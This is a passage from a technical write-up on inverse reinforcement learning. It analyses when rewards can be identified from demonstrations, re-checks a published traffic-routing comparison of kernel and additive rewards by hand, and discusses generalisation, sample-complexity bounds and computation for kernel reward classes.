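These are worst cases that depend on very large potentials, which can make the effect of a small change in the dynamics arbitrarily large. But suppose the potential varies by at most R between states, and the old and new next-state distributions differ by at most δ in total variation. Then the last term in the equation above is at most γδR, and the best policy for the recovered reward loses at most 2γδR/(1 − γ) under the true reward.

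The smallest-norm reward has a norm no larger than the true reward's, so with a Gaussian kernel R is at most 4‖r‖/(1 − γ). This bound is loose. For the driver at width 1 it is 113, while the actual R is 1.5. Even so, it means the smallest-norm reward can't go arbitrarily wrong after a tiny change in the dynamics, while other rewards in the same family can.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

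Better evidence comes from watching experts with the same reward under different dynamics or discount factors. Each expert has an unknown value function, and both must imply the same reward:

log π₁ + V₁ − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂ + V₂ − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)]

Each state-action pair gives one equation, so the system has |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments are different enough, the system either has no solution or determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the obstacle in terms of potentials. The reward remains ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. Rolland and colleagues restate the condition as one that a computer can check, namely that the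 system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

The driver's two roads meet this condition. On the road where speed has no effect on the police, shaping can add any function of the state. On the road where speed does have an effect, the only shaping terms that are functions of the state alone are constants. The only change to the reward that fits both roads is therefore a constant. A second environment can also reveal that a class of rewards is misspecified, even if the class fit the first environment perfectly. The additive reward that perfectly fits the new road predicts 73 per cent speeding near the police on the earlier road, where the recorded figure is 27 per cent, and no other additive weights fit both roads.

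Two discount factors on one road can also be enough. Rolland and colleagues show that this works if and only if every non-constant function of the next state has an expected value that depends on the action in at least one current state. The road where speed affects the police meets this condition, but the earlier road does not.

In a gridworld of 100 states, two experts who faced different amounts of random movement were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as were two who differed only in their discount factors. When the dynamics are estimated, errors can make the rank appear sufficient when it is not. A stricter condition therefore requires the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. Environments that are nearly alike satisfy the rank condition but may fail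 this one, and the recovered reward would then mostly reflect estimation errors.

Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, as with the weather, or with police cars that appear regardless of the driver. Demonstrations cannot show whether the driver likes rainy days, because adding any function g of an exogenous variable to the reward leaves every expert's behaviour unchanged. This holds because, in every environment, some potential on that variable alone has exactly g as its shaping term.

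A planner does not need to know this either, as long as the agent cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for this weaker goal. It tests whether watching an expert in the target environment would narrow the set of possible rewards. If it would not, every reward that fits the existing experts leads to the right policy in the target. In a windy gridworld with 400 states, four experts with different wind distributions were enough to plan correctly under other winds, although the reward was never identifiable.

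Their example from finance shows how good features can make a reward identifiable. A firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates exogenously, in a model with 400 states. With two experts, the matrix has rank 552, far below the 799 needed to identify an unrestricted reward. When the reward must be a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the corresponding matrix reaches its full rank of 803, and the reward is identifiable exactly, including its level. The true reward in this model is a weighted sum of those three features, so the restriction is correct by construction. The additive driver example applies the same calculation to a case where the restriction is not correct by construction.

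Games raise a similar problem, because the other players' behaviour is part of each player's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that one fixed pair of policies can identify a follower's exact reward only if the resulting linear system is invertible.

### Restricting the reward itself

A reward that depends only on the state leaves less room for ambiguity. Comparing an action a with a reference action a₀ in the same state cancels the reward, so

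log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) = γ ( E_a[V(s′)] − E_a₀[V(s′)] )

All of the expert's preferences must then come from where the actions lead. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this equation determines V up to a constant. Under deterministic dynamics, an equivalent condition is that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead directly to either of them, depending on the action.

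Fu, Luo and Levine proposed a condition of this kind in 2018 for adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's and recovers the reward from it. Cao and colleagues found the statement of the condition unclear about the role of actions, and the condition insufficient under some interpretations. For example, if only one action is available, the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, even if every state is linked to every other. Kang adds that the result for adversarial IRL also requires deterministic transitions and training to an exact optimum. With random transitions, the method can fail to separate reward from potential.

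Demonstrations are more likely to expose a false state-only restriction than a false additive one, because a state-only reward has only |S| − 1 free differences in value with which to fit |S|(|A| − 1) preferences. On a clear road, both of the driver's speeds lead to the same distribution over next states, so any state-only reward predicts speeding half the time. The driver speeds 73 per cent of the time, which no state-only reward can match.

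A known deadline can also help identify the reward. If the reward stays the same at every step but the task ends at a known time, the expert's policy changes as the end approaches, and each step supplies new equations. Kim and colleagues used this to identify rewards under deterministic dynamics, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to random dynamics. The actions must be able to produce enough different patterns of visits, and there must be a single time at which the expert could be in any of the states. The reward cannot be identified in a system that strictly alternates between two groups of states, because adding 1 to the rewards in one group and subtracting 1/γ from those in the other can leave every choice unchanged. A system with three states that allows moves from A to B or C, from B to A, and from C to B has loops of two and three steps, and a horizon of seven steps is enough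 to identify its reward.

If the reward changes over time, each of the T steps has its own potential, which leaves T|S| free parameters. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, write all the consistent rewards as the solutions of one linear system and search those solutions for a simple one. They give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for finding the reward that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and extends each constant stretch as far as the policy allows. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, a harder problem that they solve approximately. Like the RKHS norm, these criteria choose among rewards that fit equally well. They are useful when the designer has reason to believe that the expert's goals rarely changed.

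### A wrong model of the expert

Everything so far assumes that the expert follows the soft Bellman equations with the dynamics and discount factor that the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate work out which departures from that assumption are harmless, and one of these is getting the amount of noise wrong. If a driver's choices are twice as noisy as the learner assumes, the inferred reward is half as large as the true one, up to shaping, and ranks policies in the same way.

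For the maximum causal entropy model, this is the only kind of error that always preserves the ranking of policies. The result is similar for Boltzmann-rational experts, who choose actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the ordinary optimal value and β sets the noise. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more error if the learner only has to find the optimal policy in the demonstrated environment. The expert then only needs to take every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error.

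Even a small error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can mislead any of these models. The size of the effect in practice depends on the reward. Suppose the learner knows that driving slowly earns 0 and watches the driver on the road where speed affects the police. If the learner assumes γ = 0.5 when the driver uses 0.9, it infers a reward of −0.75 instead of −1 for speeding near the police, which is a tolerable mistake.

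A short-sighted driver leads to a worse error. Suppose the driver ignores the future entirely and gains 1 from speeding on a clear road and 0.2 from speeding near the police. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 attributes some of the speeding near the police to a wish to get away from them, and infers a reward of −0.10 for it. The sign is wrong, so a planner using this reward on the earlier road would slow down where the driver prefers to speed. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, so their preferences between rewards at two dates change as the dates approach, and no single value of γ describes them.

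Skalse and Abate also prove that, in any model where the policy varies continuously with the reward, small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The proof uses rewards close to zero. A driver who gains 0.01 from speeding near the police and one who loses 0.01 may differ by only half a percentage point in how often they speed there, even though they have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate consider such weak preferences unlikely and suggest excluding them, for example by setting a minimum size for the reward.

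Learning the model of the expert from the same demonstrations does not solve this problem. As Skalse and Abate recount, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner that infers both the reward and how the expert chooses, and prefers simple explanations, always has degenerate solutions. For example, the driver's record fits a person who dislikes speeding near the police and usually acts on that dislike as well as it fits a person who likes speeding there and usually does the opposite of what they want.

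## A traffic-routing comparison checked by hand

The additive reward for the driver near police cars reproduced behaviour that depends on an interaction, because the dynamics made up for the missing feature. The same thing can happen in the traffic-routing experiment that Anahtarci and colleagues used to compare a kernel reward with an additive one. The short calculations below, which are not in their paper, use its published transition probabilities to show what each class of reward can express there.

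### The experiment

Drivers choose between a short main road and a longer alternative at four levels of congestion. Each list in the table gives the chances that the next level is light, light-medium, medium-heavy or heavy.

| Congestion now | Expert takes main road | Next level after main road | Next level after alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 0.85 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.08, 0.02 |
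| Light-medium | 0.70 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Medium-heavy | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25 |

The population also affects the transitions. Whichever road a driver takes, the chance of heavy traffic rises by 0.3 times the share of drivers in heavy traffic, and the chance of light traffic falls by the same amount. The stated population shares are 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, where the last is the share in heavy traffic, so the shift is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The discount factor is 0.9.

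Anahtarci and colleagues set the expert's probabilities directly rather than deriving them from a reward. The experiment therefore has no true reward to recover and tests only whether each method reproduces the policy.

The additive reward has ten parameters: one for each congestion level, one for each road and one for each of the four population shares. The kernel reward has twelve: one for each level and one for each of eight anchor points, which are all the combinations of level and road. Both fits used 10,000 steps of gradient ascent, with a step size of 0.005 for the additive reward and 0.003 for the kernel reward. The expert's feature expectations were calculated exactly, so sampling noise affected neither fit.

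The reported policy error was 0.10 per cent for the kernel reward and 11.60 per cent for the additive reward. These figures are the printed probabilities of taking the main road.

| Congestion | Expert | Additive fit | Kernel fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Light-medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Medium-heavy | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Anahtarci and colleagues conclude that "representational capacity (not optimization) is the bottleneck". They argue that an additive reward favours the same road by the same amount at every level, so it cannot make drivers prefer the main road in light traffic and the alternative in heavy traffic. They left out features that combine level and road because these would "trivially enable perfect fitting" and hide the limitation.

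### What the parameter counts hide

Many of the parameters are redundant, so the counts of twelve and ten make the comparison look closer than it is. The fit holds the population at its observed distribution, so the four population features are the same in every situation and together add only a constant. The level indicators can already represent a constant, and so can the road indicators, which leaves 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 independent dimensions.

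The eight kernel functions can produce any table of eight rewards, so the four extra level parameters are redundant. The comparison is therefore between a reward class with five dimensions and one with eight. An additive reward with all the level-road combinations would also have eight dimensions, and would be the same class as the kernel reward at this population distribution. The kernel fits perfectly because it can match any table, as the additive reward could if it included those combinations.

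The kernel also does little smoothing here. If the levels are coded 0 to 3 and the roads 0 and 1, a width of 0.5 gives neighbouring levels a similarity of 0.135 and levels two apart 0.0003. The reward is therefore close to a lookup table with a separate entry for each combination.

The additive class's five dimensions could still be enough. One is a constant that affects no choice, which leaves four parameters to fit the policy's four probabilities, one per level.

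### An additive reward that fits exactly

Write the additive reward as f(x) + g(a), where x is the congestion level and a is the road, and let Δg be g(main) − g(alternative). In the soft Bellman model, the log-odds of taking the main road are

log π(main | x) − log π(alt | x) = Δg + γ Σ [ P(y | x, main) − P(y | x, alt) ] V(y), summing over next levels y

The level rewards f cancel from the immediate comparison, but they still determine V. Because each level has its own parameter, f can be chosen to produce any values V. The unknowns are therefore Δg and V.

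Adding a constant to V changes no choice, so let V be 0 in light traffic, and write V₁, V₂ and V₃ for its values at the other three levels. The population's effect is the same on both roads and cancels. Putting in the printed probabilities gives one equation per level:

1.735 = Δg − 0.045 V₁

0.847 = Δg + 0.09 V₁

−0.201 = Δg − 0.045 V₁ + 0.09 V₂ + 0.045 V₃

−1.386 = Δg − 0.09 V₁ − 0.045 V₂ + 0.225 V₃

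Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.135 V₁ = −0.887, so V₁ = −6.57 and Δg = 1.44. The other two equations become

0.09 V₂ + 0.045 V₃ = −1.935

−0.045 V₂ + 0.225 V₃ = −3.417

and their solution is V₂ = −12.65 and V₃ = −17.71.

Subtracting the road's share from r(x, a) = log π(a | x) + V(x) − γE[V(y)] gives the level rewards. In heavy traffic, the next level after the alternative has an expected value of −10.76, including the population's effect, so the reward for the alternative is log 0.8 − 17.71 + 0.9 × 10.76 = −8.25. If Δg is split evenly, the main road gets 0.72 and the alternative −0.72, so the reward for heavy traffic itself is −8.25 + 0.72 = −7.53. The same calculation gives 1.77 for light traffic, −2.24 for light-medium and −5.21 for medium-heavy.

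This additive reward reproduces the expert's four probabilities exactly. It describes drivers who always like the main road and increasingly dislike congestion. In heavy traffic they leave the main road because it keeps them in heavy traffic half the time, while the alternative does so a quarter of the time.

An additive reward can reproduce any policy that gives both roads some probability, not only the expert's. With γ taken out as a common factor, the determinant of the four equations is 0.004125, which is nonzero, so they have a solution for any log-odds on the left-hand side. The road term is essential. If the reward depends only on the state, Δg is zero, and the light-traffic equation gives V₁ = −38.5 while the light-medium equation gives V₁ = 9.4, so both can't hold.

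Two details of the experiment are only approximate, but neither affects this result. The printed population shares are not quite stationary, since the share in heavy traffic rises from 0.05 to 0.079 after one step under the expert's policy. The equations for Δg and V do not involve population shares, so correcting the shares would change only the level rewards. The feature expectations stop after 32 steps, which drops about 3 per cent of the discounted total, but a fitted policy identical to the expert's matches the expert's features over any number of steps.

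An additive reward cannot reverse a preference based on immediate rewards alone, but it can in this model because drivers choose by Q, which also includes future rewards. In the additive fit that Anahtarci and colleagues report, the road weights are 0.67 and −0.67, which on their own would put 79 per cent of drivers on the main road at every traffic level. The fitted probability of choosing the main road instead falls from 0.73 in light traffic to 0.48 in heavy traffic, a slight reversal.

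### Why the additive fit fell short

The additive run ended with a gradient norm of 0.037, compared with 0.001 for the kernel run. The additive run probably stopped before converging. The exact additive solution matches the expert's features and has zero gradient, and because the log-likelihood is concave, the ascent could not have got stuck at a lower local maximum. Anahtarci and colleagues instead take the larger gradient norm as a sign that no additive reward can match the expert's features.

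The curvature of the log-likelihood supports this. Near the exact solution, the curvature is about 3 in the direction that changes the overall preference for the main road, so gradient ascent fits that preference quickly. The other three independent directions have curvatures of about 0.031, 0.016 and 0.005. They mostly change the level rewards, which affect the choice of road only through small differences in where the roads lead. Each step of gradient ascent removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the step size times the curvature. After 10,000 steps of size 0.005, about 21, 45 and 79 per cent of the original error in those three directions remains.

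Treating these curvatures as constant and starting from zero gives a rough estimate of where the run should have stopped. The policy error here is the square root of the summed squared errors in all eight probabilities, as Anahtarci and colleagues define it for the kernel.

| After 10,000 steps | Rough estimate | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road weights | ±0.65 | ±0.67 |
| Gradient norm | 0.047 | 0.037 |
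| Policy error | 0.16 | 0.116 |

The reported run is slightly ahead of the estimate on all three measures. This is expected because the curvature is mostly higher earlier in the run, when the fitted choices are closer to even.

The printed additive probabilities do not match these figures. Their error by the same definition is 0.47, not 0.116, and putting them into the four equations gives Δg = 0.90, not the 1.34 implied by the road weights. They may come from an earlier point in the run or from a different run. They too look like an unfinished fit, since the values they imply are 0, −2.1, −4.4 and −6.1, about a third of the exact solution.

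At the same step size, the additive fit would need more than 100,000 steps to match the kernel's error of 0.1 per cent. With a step size of 0.2, which would still be stable near the solution, it would need about 3,000.

Plain gradient ascent works much better with the kernel reward than with the additive one. The kernel can change the reward for one road at one level directly, so its lowest curvature is about 0.2, and 10,000 steps of 0.003 remove more than 99 per cent of the error. Adding the level-road combinations to the feature list would have a similar benefit, as would a method that accounts for curvature, such as Newton's method.

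The later consumer-choice test by Alkır and colleagues has the same design, with eight anchors on eight state-action pairs, but it includes no additive reward for comparison. An additive reward would have worked there too. The log-odds of staying with the current provider are Δg + 0.8 × (the value of being with the current provider − the value of being with the other). Suppose Δg is 5, and provider 1 is worth 12.5 more than provider 2 to customers who prefer provider 1, while the others value both equally. The log-odds of staying for customers who prefer provider 1 are then 15 when they are with provider 1 and −5 when they are with provider 2. Everyone else has log-odds of 5. Each of the expert's actions gets a probability of at least 0.993, whereas the lowest in the kernel fit was 0.935.

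### Making the two roads alike

The two classes make different predictions when the dynamics change. Shaping leaves many rewards that fit the traffic data perfectly, and the simplest is r(x, a) = log π(a | x), for which V is zero everywhere. Under this reward, drivers in heavy traffic prefer the alternative regardless of the congestion that follows. Cao and colleagues point out that treating V as constant amounts to assuming the expert is short-sighted. This reward is in the kernel class but not the additive class.

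Now suppose roadworks change the network so that both roads have the same chances of leading to each level of congestion. Expected future rewards are then the same for both roads, so the choice between them depends only on the immediate rewards.

| Congestion | Main road, original network | Main road, reward log π | Main road, additive reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
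| Light-medium | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Medium-heavy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

In heavy traffic, one reward predicts that a fifth of drivers take the main road, and the other predicts four-fifths. The two rewards explain the original data equally well, but a planner deciding which road to widen would reach opposite conclusions from them. Other rewards that fit perfectly give predictions in between. For example, halving the additive solution's V gives a reward that predicts a main-road share of 0.51.

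A kernel fit started from zero would end close to log π. With the coding of levels and roads assumed earlier, the smallest-norm reward predicts roughly 0.24 for the main road in heavy traffic. This prediction depends on the norm, which is smaller when each combination has its own reward than when large differences in value between levels explain the reversal. The additive class contains only one reward that fits, up to a constant, so the norm isn't needed to select one.

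The experiment cannot show which prediction is better, since nobody specified a reward for these drivers. Real drivers do avoid congestion, which may make the additive account sound more natural, but that account requires a very strong dislike of it. The reward for heavy traffic is 9.3 lower than for light traffic at every step, more than six times the advantage of the main road over the alternative. Observing the same drivers after the roadworks would show which prediction is better, because the two networks together determine the reward up to a constant.

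## Generalising from limited demonstrations

Demonstrations rarely cover every situation a planner will meet, and rewards that fit them equally well can disagree elsewhere. Two rewards that fitted the traffic data equally well, for example, gave opposite predictions after the roadworks. Predictions in new situations therefore depend on what the reward class assumes. A kernel class assumes that similar situations have similar rewards, while a fixed-feature class assumes that the same weights apply everywhere.

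### What smoothness guarantees

By the reproducing property, the difference between a kernel reward's values at z and z′ is the inner product of r with k(·, z) − k(·, z′). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|r(z) − r(z′)| ≤ ‖r‖ · √( k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′) )

For a Gaussian kernel, the square root is √(2 − 2 exp(−d²/2σ²)), where d is the distance between the two situations and σ is the kernel's width. The table gives the square root at two widths.

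| Distance d | Largest change per unit of norm, σ = 1 | Largest change per unit of norm, σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.16 |

If a kernel reward has norm 2 and σ = 1, knowing its value at one point fixes its value to within 0.2 at any point 0.1 away. At large distances, the bound on the difference between the two values levels off at √2 times the norm. For a fixed-feature reward, the difference is at most ‖θ‖ times the distance between the two feature vectors, and this bound can grow without limit unless the features are bounded.

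For a given norm, the wider kernel gives the stronger guarantee, but the same reward can have a larger norm under it. The reward of the driver who speeds on a clear road and slows near the police has norm 2.84 at width 1 and 8.77 at width 2. This reward changes by 2 between driving fast on a clear road and driving fast near the police. The inequality allows a change of up to 2.5 at width 1 and 4.3 at width 2. So the guarantee is useful only with a good bound on the norm of the true reward, which demonstrations don't provide.

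### Sharp boundaries

Many preferences change abruptly. Suppose the reward for speeding drops from 1 to −1 between 2.1 and 1.9 car-lengths from a police car. The inequality then requires a norm of at least 10 for a kernel width of 1 car-length, and at least 20 for a width of 2. Halving the gap doubles these bounds, and a true step would need an infinite norm.

A penalised fit therefore makes the reward change gradually, and the position of the boundary depends on where the data lie. If the reward for speeding is known to be 1 at 2.5 car-lengths and −1 at 0.5, the smallest-norm reward crosses zero halfway, at 1.5. A planner using this reward would speed between 1.5 and 2 car-lengths, where the real driver slows down.

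The problem is worse for collisions, because experts avoid them. Suppose a driver never comes within a metre of another car, the reward at one metre is 1, and the reward is fitted using a Gaussian kernel with a width of one metre. With no other information, the smallest-norm reward for touching the other car is 0.61. If the true reward for contact is −100, the true reward's norm is at least 114, while the fitted reward's norm is 1. The smoothness inequality holds for both rewards but does not bound the difference between them.

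The driver's avoidance of contact carries some information if contact was possible and the fit has an anchor point there. But in the noisy-expert model, 1,000 decisions without a collision are almost as likely under a penalty of 10 as under a penalty of 100. If the boundary is known, the designer can add an indicator for contact to the kernel reward and choose its weight by hand. If the boundary's position is unknown, a warped kernel, as in GPIRL, can help when there are demonstrations on both sides of it.

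### Far from the data

Suppose the demonstrations cover speeds up to 30 metres per second, and over that range the reward rises by 0.1 for each extra metre per second. A reward that is linear in speed gives 6 at 60 metres per second and 12 at 120. With this reward, a planner controlling a faster car would drive at the car's top speed. A reward built from Gaussian kernels of width 10, with no anchor above 30, is almost zero at 60 because every kernel function has fallen to 0.011 or less. With that reward, the planner would settle near the demonstrated speeds. Both predictions come from the assumed form of the reward, not from the data. The linear prediction is right for a quantity such as a fuel bill, which grows in proportion to use.

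The kernel reward is about zero in unfamiliar situations. Whether that makes a planner cautious depends on the rewards of familiar situations. In the penalised maximum causal entropy fit, those rewards are generally positive for situations the expert visits more often than the model predicts and negative for situations the expert visits less often, so the reward of an unfamiliar situation falls between the two.

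For the driver who always speeds on a clear road and slows near the police, the fit with a penalty of 0.1 assigns a reward of 0.97 to each of the driver's choices and −0.97 to each alternative. Suppose a new road has a pavement, which the demonstrated road lacked, and driving on it is three kernel widths from any demonstrated situation. The reward for driving on the pavement is then at most 0.011 × 0.97, or about 0.01. The planner sensibly ranks good driving on the road above this, but it will choose the pavement if the only other option is speeding past a police car, which has a reward of −0.97.

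The designer has to add a separate penalty for distance from the data, for example one based on the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. Adding a negative constant to the whole reward would not help, because it lowers the reward equally in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

A fixed-feature reward with an indicator for the pavement does worse here. The indicator is 0 throughout the demonstrations, so gradient ascent leaves its weight at its initial value of zero. The planner then assigns the same value to driving on the pavement as to driving on the road.

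### A different crowd

In mean-field games, the reward can also depend on the population's distribution. Anahtarci and colleagues placed all eight anchors for their traffic experiment at the demonstrated distribution μ_E, written d_E earlier. As in the market with two service providers, the kernel part of the reward therefore shrinks by one common factor at any other distribution μ:

r(x, a, μ) = λ(x) + exp( −‖μ − μ_E‖² / 2σ² ) · h(x, a, μ_E)

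where x is the congestion level and a is the road. They used σ = 0.5. If 21 per cent of all drivers moved from light traffic to heavy traffic, μ would shift by 0.3 and the factor would be exp(−0.18), or 0.84. The immediate preference for one road over the other would shrink by 16 per cent at every congestion level. If every driver were in heavy traffic, the factor would be 0.08 and the immediate preference would almost disappear.

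Demonstrations from one equilibrium contain no evidence about how preferences change with the crowd, so the fitted reward would respond in the same way whether these drivers enjoy company or hate crowds. How much the preference shrinks depends on the kernel width, and at σ = 1 the first shift would reduce it by only 4 per cent.

The term λ(x) does not shrink, which adds a further ambiguity. Moving a function of the congestion level from λ to h leaves the reward the same at μ_E but changes it everywhere else. In the exact additive solution for this experiment, the reward for heavy traffic is 9.3 lower than for light traffic. If that difference were in h instead of λ, it would shrink by 1.5 after the first shift, which is about as large as the main road's advantage over the alternative.

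The additive baseline cannot learn the effect of the crowd either, because its population features never vary in the data. Even with the right weights, these features would add the same amount to the reward for both roads, so a change in the crowd could never change which road drivers prefer.

Anahtarci and colleagues motivate their method partly by its use in predicting equilibria and designing controls. A new toll would change the crowd, so predicting the toll's effect requires knowing the reward at distributions other than μ_E. Observing the same drivers on ordinary weekdays and on public holidays, with anchors at both distributions, would give the fit some evidence about how the reward depends on the crowd.

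### How many demonstrations

For fixed features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the sharpest available guarantee. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's trajectory distribution and the fitted policy's, which is zero when the two are the same. When the number of demonstrations n is large and rewards have the scale used here, the expected divergence exceeds the best the class can achieve by about d*/(2n). Earlier bounds on this excess shrank only as 1/√n. Cutting the excess tenfold therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations under the new result, rather than a hundred times as many.

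The number d* is the effective dimension:

d* = tr( Σ H⁻¹ )

where Σ is the covariance of a trajectory's total features and H is the curvature of the loss at the best weights. If the class contains the true reward and nothing in the environment is random, d* equals the number of features. Randomness can raise it. Take the driver who speeds with probability 0.73 on a clear road and 0.27 near the police, and suppose each trip has one decision, with police near half the time. Two features are enough, fast and fast × near, but d* is 3.5. The extra 1.5 comes from chance variation in how many recorded trips involve police.

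The ordinary log-likelihood is not affected by this variation, and its effective dimension is 2. But *Fast Rates* proves that when transitions are random, the log-likelihood is generally not concave in the reward. It is an open problem whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical in this setting.

A class that is too small can predict better than the correct one when data are scarce. If the driver's only feature is speed, the fitted policy speeds half the time everywhere, and the divergence never falls below 0.111 per trip. However, this class has an effective dimension of only 1. By the large-sample formula, its total error after n trips is 0.111 + 0.5/n, compared with 1.77/n for the correct class. The formula is rough for such small samples, but it suggests the smaller class predicts the driver better up to about 11 trips.

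Counting features is not useful for a kernel with a norm penalty, because the penalty nearly removes most of them. In kernel ridge regression, the usual effective dimension is Σ λₘ/(λₘ + c), where λₘ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel values and c is the penalty. Each eigenvector adds nearly 1 to this sum if its eigenvalue is much larger than c, and nearly 0 if it is much smaller. On the driver's four points with c = 0.1, the effective dimension is 3.6 at width 0.5, 3.3 at width 1 and 2.5 at width 2. A wider kernel needs less data because it rules out more rewards before any data is seen.

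Vakili and Olkhovskaya use a related measure, the maximum information gain, in their work on ordinary reinforcement learning. It is the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/ρ) over all sets of t observations, where ρ is the penalty. It grows like d log t for a linear kernel in d dimensions, and like a power of log t for a Gaussian kernel. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, it grows roughly as t^(1/p), where p = 1 + 2ν/d and ν measures smoothness. With ν = 2.5, the exponent 1/p is 0.29 in two dimensions and 0.8 in twenty. For a rough reward in many dimensions, the maximum information gain can therefore grow almost as fast as the number of observations.

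Comparable rates for kernel rewards in IRL are scarce. *Fast Rates* covers only finite lists of features and leaves richer classes to later work, and Anahtarci and colleagues do the same with finite samples. A slower guarantee follows from the bound on the error in the expert's feature expectation. Suppose the learner picks the policy whose feature expectation is closest to the average over m demonstrations. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the chosen policy is at most twice the sampling error away from the expert. With a Gaussian kernel, its expected loss in value is therefore at most

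2‖r‖ / ( (1 − γ) √m )

For the driver with γ = 0.9, reducing this bound to 0.5 takes about 13,000 demonstrations at width 1 and about 120,000 at width 2, because the norm is larger at width 2. The guarantee covers imitation only on the demonstrated road.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then uses least squares to select one reward from all those that fit that policy. The selected reward may not be the expert's. The error in estimating it shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the complexity of the model.

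### A guarantee for continuous states

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, count observed transitions, rather than demonstrations, as samples. They assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly but doesn't know the dynamics, and can try any action in any state and observe the next state. The state is a single number between −1 and 1. They write both the reward and the transition probabilities as sums of orthonormal functions, such as sines and cosines, and keep the first k of them.

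The method draws random states, observes one transition from each, and averages products of the basis functions to estimate the k × k matrix of transition coefficients for each action. It then uses a linear program to find the reward coefficients α with the smallest sum of |αᵢ| that make the expert's action better than every alternative by at least 1 at each state in a grid. This requirement on the expert's action is a continuous version of Ng and Russell's condition. A number of transitions proportional to k² log(k/δ) is enough to return, with probability 1 − δ, a reward for which the expert's policy is strictly optimal. The guarantee does not resolve the usual ambiguity, since many rewards can make the same policy optimal.

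The theorem requires γΔ < ½, where Δ bounds the absolute row sums of the transition matrix. If the orthonormal basis includes a constant function, one of those sums is at least 1 because transition probabilities sum to 1, so the theorem covers only discount factors below one half. The reported test of the full algorithm used γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, which does not meet the theorem's condition, but the failure rate still fell with n/k² as the theory predicts.

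The bound's constants are also large. With γ = 0.3, Δ = 1, five basis functions, three actions, a margin term of 0.04 and a 10 per cent chance of failure, it requires about 37 billion transitions.

The computation needed for the direct extension to d dimensions grows exponentially with d. Dexter and colleagues avoid this when the state splits into small groups of variables whose transitions are independent of one another. They solve each group separately and add the resulting rewards. This works only if the same policy is optimal for every group's reward. The summed reward also contains no interactions between groups, so it could not express a preference for speed that reverses near the police if speed and proximity to the police were in different groups.

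### Computing with many anchors

A fixed-feature reward with k features takes about k multiplications to evaluate at one point, while a kernel reward with M anchors takes M kernel evaluations. Methods that invert the matrix of kernel values, such as GPIRL, also need computation that grows with the cube of M. Vakili and Olkhovskaya point to sparse Gaussian processes and the Nyström method, which approximates the full matrix using a subset of its columns. In some cases, these make the computation for the inversion linear in the number of data points.

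Random features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, remove the matrix altogether. For a Gaussian kernel, the designer draws D random frequencies ωⱼ, with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate, and D random phases bⱼ between 0 and 2π. The features are

φⱼ(z) = √(2/D) · cos( ωⱼ · z + bⱼ )

The average of φ(z) · φ(z′) over the random draws equals k(z, z′), and for any one pair of points the standard error is at most 1/√D. With D = 1,000 features, the approximate kernel is typically within about 0.03 of the true one.

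The result is a fixed-feature reward, so the convex search for weights and the rates for linear rewards both apply. The reward can include an interaction between speed and police that nobody specified.

Away from the data, though, the approximate reward settles into small fluctuations around zero, because cosines do not decay. For the driver's reward with 1,000 random features, these fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 0.09. A planner that searches a large unfamiliar region will find the highest peaks, which may be several times that size.

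None of these shortcuts reduces the cost of solving the soft Bellman equations, which can dominate when there are many states.

### Choosing the class from data

Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, let the demonstrations choose between candidate reward classes. Like Metelli and colleagues, they rely on the gradient of the expected reward being zero at an optimal policy. For each candidate reward, they estimate that gradient from M recorded trajectories and treat its size as the error. They then choose the class F and the reward within it that minimise

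average error + 2R(F)

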